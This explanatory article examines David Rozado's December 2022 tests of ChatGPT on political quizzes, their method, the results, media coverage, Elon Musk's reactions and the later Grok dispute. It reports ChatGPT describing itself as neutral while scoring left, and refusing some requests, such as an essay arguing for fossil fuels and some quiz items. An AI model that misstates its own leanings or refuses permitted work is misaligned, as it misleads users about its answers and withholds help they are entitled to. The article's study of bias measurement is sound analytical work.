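# David Rozado's December 2022 tests of ChatGPT on political quizzes

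## The quizzes and how Rozado put them to ChatGPT

In early December 2022 David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, asked ChatGPT the questions from four online political quizzes. The American company OpenAI had released the chatbot days earlier. Rozado entered its replies into the quizzes, and all four scored them as left-leaning. He published the results on the newsletter platform Substack and, the following week, in the magazine Reason. They were among the first published measurements of the chatbot's politics. How reliable the scores are depends on how the quizzes work and how he asked the questions.

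OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, and Morris (2025) repeats this figure in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, could trace the early growth claim only to one tweet by Altman. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt it, but pointed out that Altman had a product to promote.

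Developers train a conversational model such as ChatGPT in two stages. They first train a base model to predict words from a very large corpus of text, much of it from the internet. They then train that model to answer users, a stage OpenAI (2022) described in its ChatGPT launch post. OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers also ranked alternative replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and then tuned ChatGPT to produce replies that would score well. A political slant could enter through the text or through the preferences of the people who ranked replies, and Rozado (2022) named both as possible causes in his Reason article, *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political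 Compass?*

Rozado had already studied bias in language software. His 2020 paper in PLoS ONE examined word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. Researchers can use these lists to measure whether the words for a group of people are closer to pleasant words or to unpleasant ones. Rozado used large sets of positive and negative words to look for kinds of bias that other researchers had underreported. His first journal paper on ChatGPT, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), also opens with a complaint about neglected biases. He argues there that work on algorithmic bias had concentrated on gender and ethnicity and had paid little attention to politics. That paper gives his employer as Te Pūkenga, the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology. He first published the December results in his newsletter, Rozado's Visual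 Analytics.

### The four quizzes

A political orientation test is a questionnaire that turns answers to political statements into a label or a position on a chart. Rozado used the Political Compass, the Pew Research Political Typology Quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Political Spectrum Quiz. All four are free online quizzes designed for people.

The Political Compass is the longest of the quizzes. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, it has 62 statements. They cover subjects from globalisation to abortion, and one concerns the slogan "From each according to his ability, to each according to his need". The possible answers are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". There is no neutral answer, so even someone without a view has to lean one way. The result is a point on a square chart, with economic views running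 from left to right and social views from authoritarian at the top to libertarian at the bottom. A National Review writer who also ran the test through ChatGPT described the upper-left corner as the place for "full-blown tyrants" and the bottom right as the place for minarchists, who want the smallest possible state. The lower-left quadrant is left-libertarian, for answers that are economically left and socially permissive.

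The makers of the Political Compass do not publish how they convert 62 answers into a point on the chart. Wikipedia's article *The Political Compass* quotes the site's FAQ, where they describe "a strict policy against releasing this information". Readers therefore have no official way to work out how far changing one answer would move the point.

Pew Research Center's quiz, *Where do you fit in the political typology?*, compares the taker with real Americans. The version online in December 2022 has 16 numbered questions, with answer options that vary by question. Many offer two opposed statements, for example that business corporations make too much profit or that most make a fair and reasonable amount. Others have a scale of three to five steps. In one, the taker rates how warmly they feel towards Democrats, and then towards Republicans, from 0 to 100. Some answers lead to a follow-up question.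 For example, a taker who prefers a bigger government must say whether it should expand its services modestly or greatly. The total is 20 questions if follow-ups and paired items are counted separately.

Those 20 answers go into a matching procedure, which Pew Research Center's *How we identified your typology group* (2021) explains. Pew calculates how closely the taker's answers match those of the typical member of each of nine groups, from Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservative, and assigns the closest. The groups themselves come from a survey of 10,221 American adults in July 2021. As Pew Research Center (2021) recounts, its researchers tried hundreds of ways of sorting the respondents into clusters with similar values before they settled on one. A result on this quiz thus locates the taker among Americans of 2021, and says nothing about where the centre lies in New Zealand or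 Germany. The procedure also returns a group for everybody. Pew warns that some patterns of answers fit none of the nine well, and that the quiz will still name the nearest. A chatbot with no coherent politics would get a label too. (Anyone who opens the quiz today will find other questions, because Pew Research Center has since replaced it with a ninth edition.)

The World's Smallest Political Quiz has ten statements, five on personal issues and five on economic ones, and three possible answers: "Agree", "Maybe" and "Disagree". Its publisher, the Advocates for Self-Government, calls itself a libertarian educational organisation in its reprint notice. According to the organisation's *About The Quiz*, its founder, Marshall Fritz, wrote the first ten questions in 1987 to go with a chart that David Nolan had devised around 1970, whose axes are personal freedom and economic freedom. In the current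 edition, Advocates for Self-Government's *World's Smallest Political Quiz* (2026), the possible results are Libertarian, Conservative, Progressive, Authoritarian and Moderate. The quiz's wording may have changed since 2022. Rozado's Reason article linked to the Fraser Institute's *World's Smallest Political Quiz* page, which offers the Advocates' version online and a Canadian one as a document, while his 2023 paper cites the Advocates directly.

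The Advocates explain the two axes without giving the points for each answer, but an invented scale can show how this type of quiz works. If "Agree" earns 2 points, "Maybe" 1 and "Disagree" 0, each axis runs from 0 to 10. A taker who agrees with four of the personal statements and answers "Maybe" to the fifth scores 9 for personal freedom. If the same taker agrees with one economic statement, answers "Maybe" to another and disagrees with three, the economic score is 3. High personal and low economic freedom put the taker in the Progressive corner. If the three economic "Disagree" answers were "Maybe" instead, the economic score would double to 6 and the point would move to the middle of that axis, although the taker would not have agreed with any more statements. A chatbot that hedges can therefore land near the centre of this chart more easily than on the Political Compass, which has no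 middle answer.

All ten statements in the 2026 edition favour less government, so agreeing with any of them moves the result towards the libertarian corner. A model that tends to agree with any statement it is given would look libertarian on this quiz for reasons that have little to do with politics.

The fourth quiz, the Political Spectrum Quiz, is on the website GoToQuiz. Bloom (2016) counts 40 questions in *Political Spectrum Quiz*, a listing for civics teachers. Takers agree or disagree with statements about social liberties, economics, foreign policy and the culture war. Like two of the other quizzes, it plots their social and economic views on separate axes. The remaining quiz, Pew's, sorts takers into groups.

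### From a statement to a chart

Rozado ran the first round on 5 and 6 December, according to the dates in The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*. For each item, he manually entered the question and the quiz's possible answers into the chat window, then selected the quiz answer that matched ChatGPT's reply. After the last item, the quiz site calculated the result and showed it as a chart or the name of a group.

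For Pew's question about profits, for instance, the prompt would contain both statements about corporations, and ChatGPT would have to choose one. This practice, called forced choice, requires the model to pick one of the quiz's fixed answers instead of replying in its own words. Critics of these tests later attacked it. Human takers face a similar constraint, since Pew tells them that if a question is difficult, they should pick the answer closest to their view, even if it isn't exactly right.

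The journalist Rob Lownie, who covered the Substack post for UnHerd (2022) on 7 December, confirms that Rozado gave ChatGPT a choice of responses from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree". The exact wording around those options is less certain. In the 2023 paper, Rozado reports that he "often" added "please choose one of the following" before the list of answers to push the system towards taking a stance, but neither his Reason article nor Lownie's report mentions that phrase. The paper reuses one December result, a Pew quiz that he gave to the 15 December version of ChatGPT, and describes the method for all its tests together, so he may well have been using the phrase by the middle of the month. That inference does not extend to the first round. Rozado wrote in Reason that he had put all the December dialogues in a repository, which he linked through the Substack post. The archive he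 deposited the following month, Rozado (2023), *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests*, belongs to the later and larger round.

The Reason article also leaves out how Rozado treated replies that matched none of the options, and whether he ran each quiz in one conversation or started a new one for each question. The second omission matters because ChatGPT's replies depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so thirty left-leaning answers in a row could make the thirty-first more likely to lean left.

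Refusals were a further difficulty. Rozado reports that the 15 December version of ChatGPT answered every question on the Pew quiz, but the version of 9 January 2023 refused some of them, so he used the December result in his paper. Refusals could be expected on Pew's thermometers, which ask about warmth towards groups such as Democrats. When Lownie pressed ChatGPT on its political leanings, it replied that language models cannot experience emotions or have personal beliefs.

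ChatGPT could answer the same Political Compass statement differently for different users. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a later critique of such tests, lists "The freer the market, the freer the people" among the quiz's 62 items. When Rozado put this statement to ChatGPT, it replied only "Disagree". Lownie tried the same statement and got "Strongly disagree", followed by a justification.

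Lownie attributed the difference to earlier interaction with the user, but it could also be due to chance. A chatbot like ChatGPT normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The two men may also have worded their prompts differently. OpenAI had warned in its launch post that ChatGPT was sensitive to small changes in phrasing and to repeated attempts at the same prompt. One reply each is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

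Both answers fall on the same side of the question, and a one-step change on one of the 62 items probably moves the final point only a little. But if many items shifted in the same direction, the point could be noticeably nearer to the centre or further from it, even within the same quadrant. A chart from a single run does not show how much the answers vary between runs.

The remedy is to give the same quiz to the same model many times and look at the spread of the results. In December 2022 this was slow work, because OpenAI did not yet offer the public an API for ChatGPT (a connection through which a program can send prompts and collect replies) and limited how fast a user could send messages. The four quizzes have 128 numbered questions in total, so ten passes would have meant pasting a question into ChatGPT, waiting for the reply and filling in the quiz answer 1,280 times. Rozado did manage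 some retakes. In the 2023 paper, he describes the variation between them as "only mild" and says that rate limits and manual testing kept him from studying it in depth.

Once researchers could automate the work, they routinely repeated the questions. Rozado (2024) gave each test to each model ten times. Motoki et al. (2023) collected 100 answers to every question because the replies vary at random. At that rate, the Political Compass alone requires 6,200 replies, far more than one person could reasonably collect by hand in the week after ChatGPT's launch.

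## What the quizzes reported in early and late December 2022

### The first round

Rozado seems to have started with Pew's quiz, the only one he named in the subtitle of his first post. It matched ChatGPT with the Establishment Liberals, as the conservative news site Campus Reform reported in *Research inconclusive on whether new chatbot is biased against conservatives*. That group is one of the liberal ones among Pew's nine, but the Progressive Left is the furthest left.

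The Political Compass put ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quadrant. *What are the politics of ChatGPT?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the chart and described the result as a mix of left-leaning and libertarian. Rozado wrote in Reason that the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Political Spectrum Quiz also classified ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning.

The agreement among the four quizzes makes it unlikely that one badly designed quiz produced the lean. But the four results are not independent, because the quizzes overlap. For example, all four include questions about how much the government should intervene in the economy, so a model with a consistent position on that subject will repeat it across the quizzes.

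On economic questions, ChatGPT favoured a minimum wage, regulation of corporations, environmental rules, higher taxes on the rich and constraints on free markets. It also supported subsidies for museums and benefits for people who refuse to work. On social questions, it opposed the death penalty and supported abortion, gay marriage, immigration and legal marijuana. Rozado also lists answers in which ChatGPT said that military funding should fall, that morality does not need religion and that white people benefit from privilege.

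These are Rozado's summaries, and at least one may go further than the quiz statement behind it. His list for the Political Compass includes "more tax the rich". Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave ChatGPT the same quiz that month, and their paper, *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023), quotes the statement as "The rich are too highly taxed". ChatGPT disagreed with it, but so would someone who thinks that current taxes on the rich are about right.

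When Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it said it was neutral, unbiased and only trying to provide facts. He objected to this claim almost as much as to its political lean, and ended his article by writing that such systems "certainly shouldn't pretend" to be neutral while showing a clear bias.

A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence about its behaviour, since the model generates it in the same way as any other reply. The description can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. ChatGPT's claims of neutrality were also sometimes qualified. The reply that Lownie published in UnHerd included a denial that language models can be biased, followed by a statement that they can reflect biases in their training data. OpenAI had warned at launch that the model would sometimes "exhibit biased behavior".

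Marginal Revolution accepted that the quizzes gave broadly similar results but emphasized other traits, calling ChatGPT "pro-Western" and "controversy minimizing". None of the four quizzes measures either trait, so their scores could neither confirm nor refute that description.

### Two explanations for the lean

Rozado thought the training corpus was the most likely cause. He expected established sources such as news outlets, universities and social media to dominate it. He argued that most professionals in those institutions lean left and that their views may influence what the institutions publish. A model trained on this text could then pick up the same slant.

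Rozado's evidence was about the professionals' politics. The Reason article has eight links on this, including a survey of British journalists, a study of party affiliation among professors at elite liberal arts colleges, and reports on political donations by Twitter employees. He gave no breakdown of the corpus and did not measure the slant of any text in it. He hedged those parts of the argument with "probably" and "it is conceivable". The Twitter links give the argument little support, because Twitter's users write the posts, not its employees. The employees' politics could still matter if they affected which posts stayed online, but Rozado did not argue that.

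He credited the other explanation to a tweet by Álvaro Barbero Jiménez, an AI researcher, who had pointed out that OpenAI tuned the model using human raters' judgments of the quality of its answers. If the raters were unrepresentative of society, Rozado wrote, they could have unintentionally passed on their own biases. He offered no evidence about who the raters were or their political views, so this explanation had even less support than the first.

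On 20 December, the writer Brian Chau argued in UnHerd (2022) that the training corpus might explain some of the bias, but that OpenAI's content policies also contributed. He described a filter that scores a text for categories such as hate and violence and flags it if a score exceeds a threshold. Such a filter could explain why ChatGPT avoids certain subjects, but it is harder to see how it would make the model answer "Disagree" to a statement about free markets. Hartmann and colleagues list the corpus, the human trainers and the filters as plausible sources of the bias but do not settle which are responsible.

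Quiz scores cannot show which of these explanations is right, because each predicts a left-leaning result. A better test would compare a base model with the conversational model developers made from it. A left lean in the base model would suggest that the corpus was the cause, while a lean that appeared only after tuning would suggest that the cause was what people did during tuning. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, later found no such lean in base models, though they answered the quizzes too poorly for a firm conclusion. Even a clear result would not show that the raters caused the lean, since OpenAI's trainers also wrote sample conversations for ChatGPT to learn from.

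### Rozado's rule on facts and values

Rozado's complaint also depends on his view of how AI systems should behave. He argued in Reason that they should give accurate information on questions that evidence can settle, but "should probably strive for political neutrality" on most normative questions where people hold a wide range of lawful opinions.

In *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, Rozado wrote that a system may, for example, take the view that vaccines do not cause autism, because scientific evidence does not support a link. It should mostly not take sides on whether abortion, the death penalty or a constitutional monarchy is desirable. If it does make a value judgement, he wrote, it should say so and give its reasons.

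When Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Political Compass statement "Possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a criminal offence", it agreed, which clearly broke Rozado's rule. Research on health and crime is relevant, but it cannot settle how to weigh personal freedom against possible harm. The quiz offers no neutral answer, so a model that strictly followed the rule would have to refuse this question and many others, and could not complete the quiz.

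In Rozado's test, ChatGPT answered "Disagree" to "The freer the market, the freer the people", which is partly a factual claim. Researchers can compare how heavily countries regulate their economies with how well they protect civil liberties. The answer also depends on what counts as freedom, for example whether a worker with no savings is free to turn down a bad job. The quiz scores "Disagree" the same way whether it meant that the evidence for the slogan is weak, which the rule would allow, or that economic freedom matters less than other kinds, which the rule would not allow.

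Another item is "Governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public". This is a normative statement, but few people would defend misleading the public, so it may not meet Rozado's condition of a wide range of opinions. Applying that condition requires deciding how much disagreement is enough, and in which country. Rozado allows for exceptions with "most" and "probably" but doesn't say how to identify them, and people with different politics are likely to list different ones.

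### The second round

OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 15 December. The *ChatGPT release notes* mention better general performance and a model "less likely to refuse to answer questions", but no change to its political answers. Rozado gave this version the same four quizzes and published the results around 24 December.

In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Rozado wrote that "something appears to have changed in ChatGPT". Its answers had moved towards the centre on three of the four quizzes, "in stark contrast" to two weeks earlier, but Campus Reform reported that the results still skewed left.

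Rozado suspected that OpenAI had moderated the model's politics. He appreciated "the system striving for neutrality" and its attempts to give arguments for both sides. He said that assistants that presented the best arguments on contested topics could help to "defuse polarization".

In his March 2023 journal paper, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, Rozado writes that the system moved towards the centre on two of the four quizzes, where he had earlier counted three. He also describes the changes between the two versions as "mild oscillations", where he had earlier described a stark contrast. He does not explain either difference.

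Neither count would be surprising if OpenAI had not changed the model. If each quiz result were equally likely to move towards the centre or away from it by chance, at least two of the four would move towards the centre 69% of the time, and at least three would do so 31% of the time. This calculation treats the quizzes as independent and ignores the size of each move, although a large shift on two quizzes could be better evidence of a change than a small one on three.

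The Pew result may have stayed the same. *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado's March 2023 report, gives ChatGPT's Pew label as "Establishment liberal", as in the first round. If that label comes from the 15 December run that his journal paper reuses, it stayed the same after the update, though individual answers could still have changed.

To interpret a shift in scores, we need to know how much they vary when the model stays the same. Rozado gave no figures for his own retakes. Rutinowski, Franke and colleagues (2024) later measured this variation in *The Self-Perception and Political Biases of ChatGPT* by giving the Political Compass ten times to the 23 March 2023 version of ChatGPT, in a new chat each time. On axes from −10 to 10, the average scores were −6.48 from left to right and −5.99 from libertarian to authoritarian. The standard deviations, which measure how far a run typically fell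 from the average, were 0.95 and 0.73.

All ten runs fell in the left-libertarian quadrant, and their average on the left-right axis was almost seven standard deviations from the centre, so one run is enough to identify the quadrant for a model this consistent.

Detecting a change between versions is harder because both runs vary. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 × 0.95, or about 1.3 points. If the December versions varied as much as the March one, chance would produce left-right differences of up to about 2.6 points in 95% of comparisons. A smaller shift could not be reliably distinguished from noise with only one run before the update and one after it.

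In the same month, Hartmann and colleagues tested ChatGPT with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that compares the taker's views on 38 statements with those of the political parties. When they repeated the quiz with identical prompts in the same order, ChatGPT's agreement with the Greens fell from 72.4% to 65.8%, while its agreement with the party they label Nationalists rose from 38.2% to 44.7%. Each change is equivalent to two and a half statements. Unless the update came between the two runs, ChatGPT's answers shifted to the right without any change to the model.

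Their Political Compass results also suggest that any change in mid-December was limited. They ran the quiz six times: in its standard form, as an exact repeat, in reversed order, with more polite prompts, with negated statements and in Spanish translation. All six charts, which they date to 19 December, place ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quadrant.

The arguments for both sides that Rozado noticed may be better evidence of a change than the scores are. Random variation can easily turn "Strongly disagree" into "Disagree", but it is less likely to make a model start explaining opposing views across many questions. Checking this would require counting how often such explanations appear in each of the two sets of dialogues.

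Even a real change would not show that OpenAI had set out to alter ChatGPT's politics. Tuning a model to refuse less often or give fuller answers could affect its political replies as a side effect. After most of a larger set of quizzes in January 2023 again placed ChatGPT on the left, Rozado described both December analyses as preliminary and based on limited data, according to The Decoder.

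## How the charts spread and Elon Musk's part

Rozado published his first post on 5 December 2022, and Rob Lownie reported on it two days later in UnHerd, a British opinion site. Because the quizzes ask about long-running issues such as nationalisation and the separation of church and state, Lownie also asked ChatGPT about current ones. ChatGPT told him that trans women are women, and that scientists did not widely accept the theory that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. The second reply is weak evidence of political bias, because it is a factual claim about what scientists believed and would show bias only if it were wrong.

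Lownie quoted Rozado's view that the training corpus was the most likely cause of the slant, and inferred that it could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI intending it. Rozado had named news outlets, universities and social media, but Lownie blamed Google and Wikipedia for favouring accepted liberal views. Wikipedia is a plausible source of training text. Google's rankings affect which pages people see, but they don't by themselves determine which pages a developer collects.

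The economist Tyler Cowen then reproduced the Political Compass chart on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The post has no clear date, but it cites Lownie, so it came out on 7 December at the earliest. Lownie had quoted an earlier remark by Cowen that ChatGPT "is considerably more objective than most humans".

Cowen was much less troubled than Rozado. He called ChatGPT "pro-Western" and "controversy minimizing", and wrote that he would not have built it very differently. He had seen someone ask ChatGPT whether Israel is an apartheid state, and it basically answered no. Cowen expected many Palestinians to object and many supporters of Israel to find the answer too lukewarm. He concluded that an AI system "simply cannot win, or even hold a draw" on politics. If he was right, the neutrality Rozado wanted would not have ended the complaints, because people also disagree about which answers are neutral.

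Cowen's post also passed on a prediction, tweeted by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on 5 December, that the fight over AI censorship would be far bigger than the one over social media. Cowen agreed. His readers thus encountered Rozado's chart as an early example in a much larger argument about who controls what AI systems say.

On 13 December Rozado presented the results in Reason, a libertarian magazine. He anticipated the reply that ChatGPT's answers were simply correct, and wrote that they would "feel obvious for many people" but not for a substantial share of the population. The page's Twitter button supplied a prewritten tweet saying that ChatGPT shouldn't pretend to be neutral while it displays "a clear political bias". A saved copy of the page shows 121 comments. None of the press reports gives view or share counts for Rozado's own tweets.

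### The dispute over OpenAI's filter

Brian Chau's UnHerd article of 20 December 2022 was the first of these pieces to challenge Rozado's explanation at length. Chau mainly criticized the "hate" category in OpenAI's content filter.

Chau's argument relied on a paper by OpenAI researchers on training the filter. They wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a demographic group, to make a hateful example, or with an object such as a black blanket, to make a harmless one. Chau noted that the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, finds differences between nationalities in how selfish people consider themselves. He thought the filter would probably flag a sentence reporting such a finding. He believed the pressure came from outside the company, particularly from discrimination law, and that the researchers were not overt partisans.

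Chau did not report running such a sentence through the filter, so this part of his case was a prediction. He also gave no example of the filter changing a quiz answer. Statements about the minimum wage or museum subsidies do not resemble the template sentences.

Rozado also tested how OpenAI's moderation system treated negative adjectives applied to different groups. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Popular AI Less Likely To Flag ‘Hateful Content’* reported that the system was less likely to flag insults aimed at white people, Republicans and men. This is evidence that the filter treated groups unevenly, but not that it affected the quiz results. When Kearns later asked him in *Q+A* where ChatGPT's bias came from, Rozado listed the training corpus, the human raters, the instructions given to them and the filters as possible sources, and said nobody outside OpenAI could know which was responsible.

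### Which outlets reported the shift

The Daily Caller, a conservative American news site, also covered the story. According to Campus Reform, its article argued that human supervision could lead ChatGPT to suppress conservative content, and cited a tweet and the Substack post by Rozado. Campus Reform added background about the technology industry, including a Republican congressman's 2021 letter to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, about alleged censorship on LinkedIn. That history may explain why conservatives distrusted OpenAI, but it is not evidence of how the company trained ChatGPT.

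Rozado's phrase about "establishment sources of information" appears in both UnHerd articles and, through the Daily Caller, in Campus Reform. His explanation for the scores therefore spread with them, although he had much less evidence for the explanation. Lownie and Chau both kept the words "most likely", but Campus Reform was less cautious and wrote that other replies by ChatGPT suggested it "relies on a left-leaning dataset". One of those replies was the answer about trans women that Lownie had published, which could just as well have come from tuning as from the dataset.

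Campus Reform reported the late-December shift towards the centre under a headline that called the research "inconclusive". Its summary line attributes the shift to a "political typology quiz", which is the name of Pew's quiz, although the label that quiz gave ChatGPT may not have changed. The Decoder reported the shift only in January, in an article mainly about the scores returning to the left.

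Lownie, Cowen, Reason and Chau had all published their articles before Rozado posted his retest around 24 December, so anyone who relied on those articles would have known only the first result.

A separate check by the Daily Caller News Foundation gives the shift a little support. The Western Journal's *Popular AI Chat Bot Gives Unsettling Answers When Asked Basic Questions*, a reprint of the foundation's report, does not mention Rozado, but the foundation's reporters tested a statement from his quizzes, "the freer the market the freer the people". In early December, ChatGPT had answered "Disagree" to Rozado and "Strongly disagree" to Lownie. As of 6 January 2023, it agreed with the statement several times. After OpenAI's update of 9 January, it repeatedly said that it had no personal opinions and gave simple arguments for both sides.

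The reporters were presumably using the 15 December version, which Rozado had found closer to the centre. Repeated agreement is harder to attribute to chance than a single reply. But this is one statement, and the reporters may have worded their request differently from Rozado. The change after 9 January also shows that one item can be a poor guide to a whole quiz, because Rozado's larger test of the later version placed it on the left again.

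### What Musk said in December 2022

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, and by December 2022 he owned Twitter. In one of his first comments on ChatGPT, a 3 December post quoted in Fortune (2022), he called the chatbot "scary good" and warned that dangerously strong AI was not far off. He also announced that month that he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data until he understood more about OpenAI's governance and revenue plans.

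Musk turned to politics on 16 December. Altman had complained on Twitter that people coaxed OpenAI's tools into racist and sexist replies and then took offence at them. Musk replied, "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly." "Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender. Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*, interprets the reply as opposing filters on ChatGPT's answers, though Musk referred to training.

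Musk made a similar comment that month about a screenshot from Alex Epstein, who wrote *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*. The Post Millennial reported that Epstein had asked ChatGPT for a ten-paragraph argument that using more fossil fuels would increase human happiness. ChatGPT refused, saying this went "against my programming". Epstein complained that it used to write such arguments. Musk responded, "There is great danger in training an AI to lie."

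The example doesn't fit Musk's charge well. A refusal to argue for fossil fuels may be one-sided, but it isn't a false statement about them. Epstein also posted an answer that ChatGPT had given him weeks earlier, when it still made the case for fossil fuels. That answer falsely claimed that there was little concrete evidence that humans were the main cause of climate change.

Musk's complaint also differed from Rozado's in treating a progressive slant as a form of lying. Rozado separated questions of fact from questions of value, and most of his quiz results concerned values. An answer opposing the death penalty, for example, takes a side without being false. Rozado came closest to Musk's complaint when he accused ChatGPT of falsely claiming to be neutral.

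There is no record of Musk sharing or answering Rozado's ChatGPT charts in December 2022. In March 2023, The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* quoted three of his replies to critics of ChatGPT (the "woke" post, the reply to Epstein and "Concerning") but did not mention Rozado. Musk could have responded to a chart without any outlet noticing.

Musk later replied "Concerning" to a screenshot posted by the journalist Aaron Sibarium, in which ChatGPT said that uttering a racial slur would be wrong even to stop a nuclear bomb. The Daily Beast gives no date for the reply, but Villarreal (2023), in *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'*, dates it to 6 February 2023.

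The other post involved Rozado's work on a different subject. In May 2023 he shared a graphic about how often news outlets used words related to racism. According to PolitiFact, Musk quoted another user's tweet about that coverage to his 139 million followers and added "massive public manipulation". PolitiFact found that the underlying study did not draw that conclusion. The study found that such words had become more common across the news media, not only at the four outlets in the graphic.

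### The Grok exchange of December 2023

Musk founded the AI company xAI in March 2023 and promised "a maximum truth-seeking AI" as an alternative to ChatGPT. Its chatbot, Grok, became available to paying subscribers of X, formerly Twitter, on 8 December that year. That day, Rozado posted a Political Compass chart that placed Grok in the left-libertarian quadrant, the same quadrant as ChatGPT, and apparently further to the left.

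This time Musk answered him directly. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) quotes his reply that the chart "exaggerates the situation" and his promise of "immediate action" to move Grok closer to political neutrality. In a second reply, he called some of the Political Compass's questions "outright ridiculous" and said many lacked nuance. His examples included the statements that first-generation immigrants "can never be fully integrated within their new country" and that whatever benefits the most successful corporations always benefits everyone in the end.

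Musk's criticism of those two items was reasonable. One contains "never" and the other "always", so many people on the moderate right would reject both, and disagreement does little to distinguish them from the left. His two replies are harder to reconcile. If the quiz is inaccurate, a better score on it would not show that Grok had become neutral, and Musk did not propose another measure.

Rozado partly accepted the criticism, agreeing that the chart showed Grok further left than some of his other tests did, according to a Washington Post report that the Press Herald reprinted. He also wrote on X that Igor Babuschkin of xAI had contacted him within minutes of the post, asked about his method and shown "genuine interest on improving Grok". Rozado praised the team and predicted a bright future for the chatbot.

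Conservative users complained over the next two weeks. The psychologist Jordan Peterson wrote that Grok was nearly as woke as ChatGPT. Musk blamed the internet text xAI had trained it on, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense", and said that Grok would improve. Rozado gave the Post a similar explanation in more neutral terms, saying that developers had probably trained both chatbots on similar text from the internet.

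Musk had come to accept the explanation Rozado had favoured a year earlier, that the lean came from the training corpus. In December 2022 Musk had spoken of people training an AI to be woke, but now his own company had a left-leaning chatbot that he clearly did not want. Grok's scores are good evidence that a model can lean left without its owner intending it. They are weaker evidence that the corpus is the cause, because xAI also had to tune Grok to answer users, and that work could have introduced a slant by accident. Text written by ChatGPT had also been spreading online for a year, so Grok may have picked up some of ChatGPT's tendencies from it.

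Some of the complaints fell outside what Rozado meant by political bias. One anti-vaccine influencer asked Grok why vaccines cause autism and objected when it replied that they do not. Rozado had given this question as an example of one where an AI system may take a side, because the evidence settles it. Moving Grok towards the middle of opinion on vaccines would have made it less accurate.

The Post asked what xAI was changing and whether the changes were the kind of interference Musk had accused OpenAI of. Musk and X did not respond. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reported that Rozado's next large study, first presented in January 2024, still placed Grok left of centre. The study came only weeks after Musk's promise, too soon to judge what xAI could do with more time.

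## From the posts to the papers, and the dispute over the method

### Fifteen quizzes in January 2023

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 9 January 2023, Rozado tested it again with a much larger set of quizzes. Of the 15 results he reported, 14 put ChatGPT on the left and one, from the Nolan Test, put it in the centre. As The Decoder reported, he dropped his December view that OpenAI seemed to be correcting the lean, and called the new results more robust. Rozado released the transcripts on 20 January, and the journal Social Sciences published his analysis, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, on 2 March.

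The count of 14 out of 15 includes the Pew result from the 15 December version. The January version leaned left on 13 of 14 quizzes.

The 15 quizzes also overlap. Six come from one website, IDRlabs, and one of those six appears to be the Spanish edition of another. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that IDRlabs lists its political coordinates quiz alongside one that tells people which Greek god they most resemble.

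The Nolan Test was the lone exception, placing ChatGPT in the centre. The World's Smallest Political Quiz also scores personal and economic issues separately, but it labelled the same version of ChatGPT "Progressive", so the difference probably came from the questions or the scoring. A year later, Rozado gave both quizzes to 24 models and found the same split, with the Nolan Test placing most of them in the centre and the other quiz placing most of them in the Progressive region. He wrote that the disparity called for more work on whether such quizzes are valid.

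Also in March 2023, the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that promotes economic choice, published Rozado's brief on the 15 results and on OpenAI's moderation filter. For the brief, Rozado also made RightWingGPT by tuning an OpenAI model on right-leaning answers, for under $300 in computing costs, and it scored on the right.

### Other researchers test ChatGPT

Hartmann and colleagues, who were also testing ChatGPT that December, ran three preregistered experiments. They filed their plans publicly before collecting the data, which makes it harder for researchers to report only the results they like.

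Their paper gives the total as 630 political statements, which seems to include repeats. They put the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements and the 62 from the Political Compass to ChatGPT six times each, and 30 from the Dutch voting quiz StemWijzer once. That makes 630 replies to 130 different statements.

The voting quizzes have an advantage over the ones Rozado used. On the Wahl-O-Mat, the parties supply their own answers, so the result measures agreement with real parties instead of a quiz maker's idea of left and right. ChatGPT's answers matched those of the Greens most closely in both Germany and the Netherlands, where the Greens had won only 14.8% and 5.2% of the vote in 2021. Some of its answers differed from theirs. For example, it supported keeping Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing and granting asylum only to people who face political persecution.

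One of the repeats reversed the meaning of each statement, so that "should penalise" became "should not penalise". Someone with firm views would switch from agreeing to disagreeing and end up at the same point on the chart. ChatGPT stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass, but Röttger and colleagues note that it looked much more centrist. Part of its original score therefore seems to have come from the quiz's wording. Rozado used the original wording, so his scores would include the same effect.

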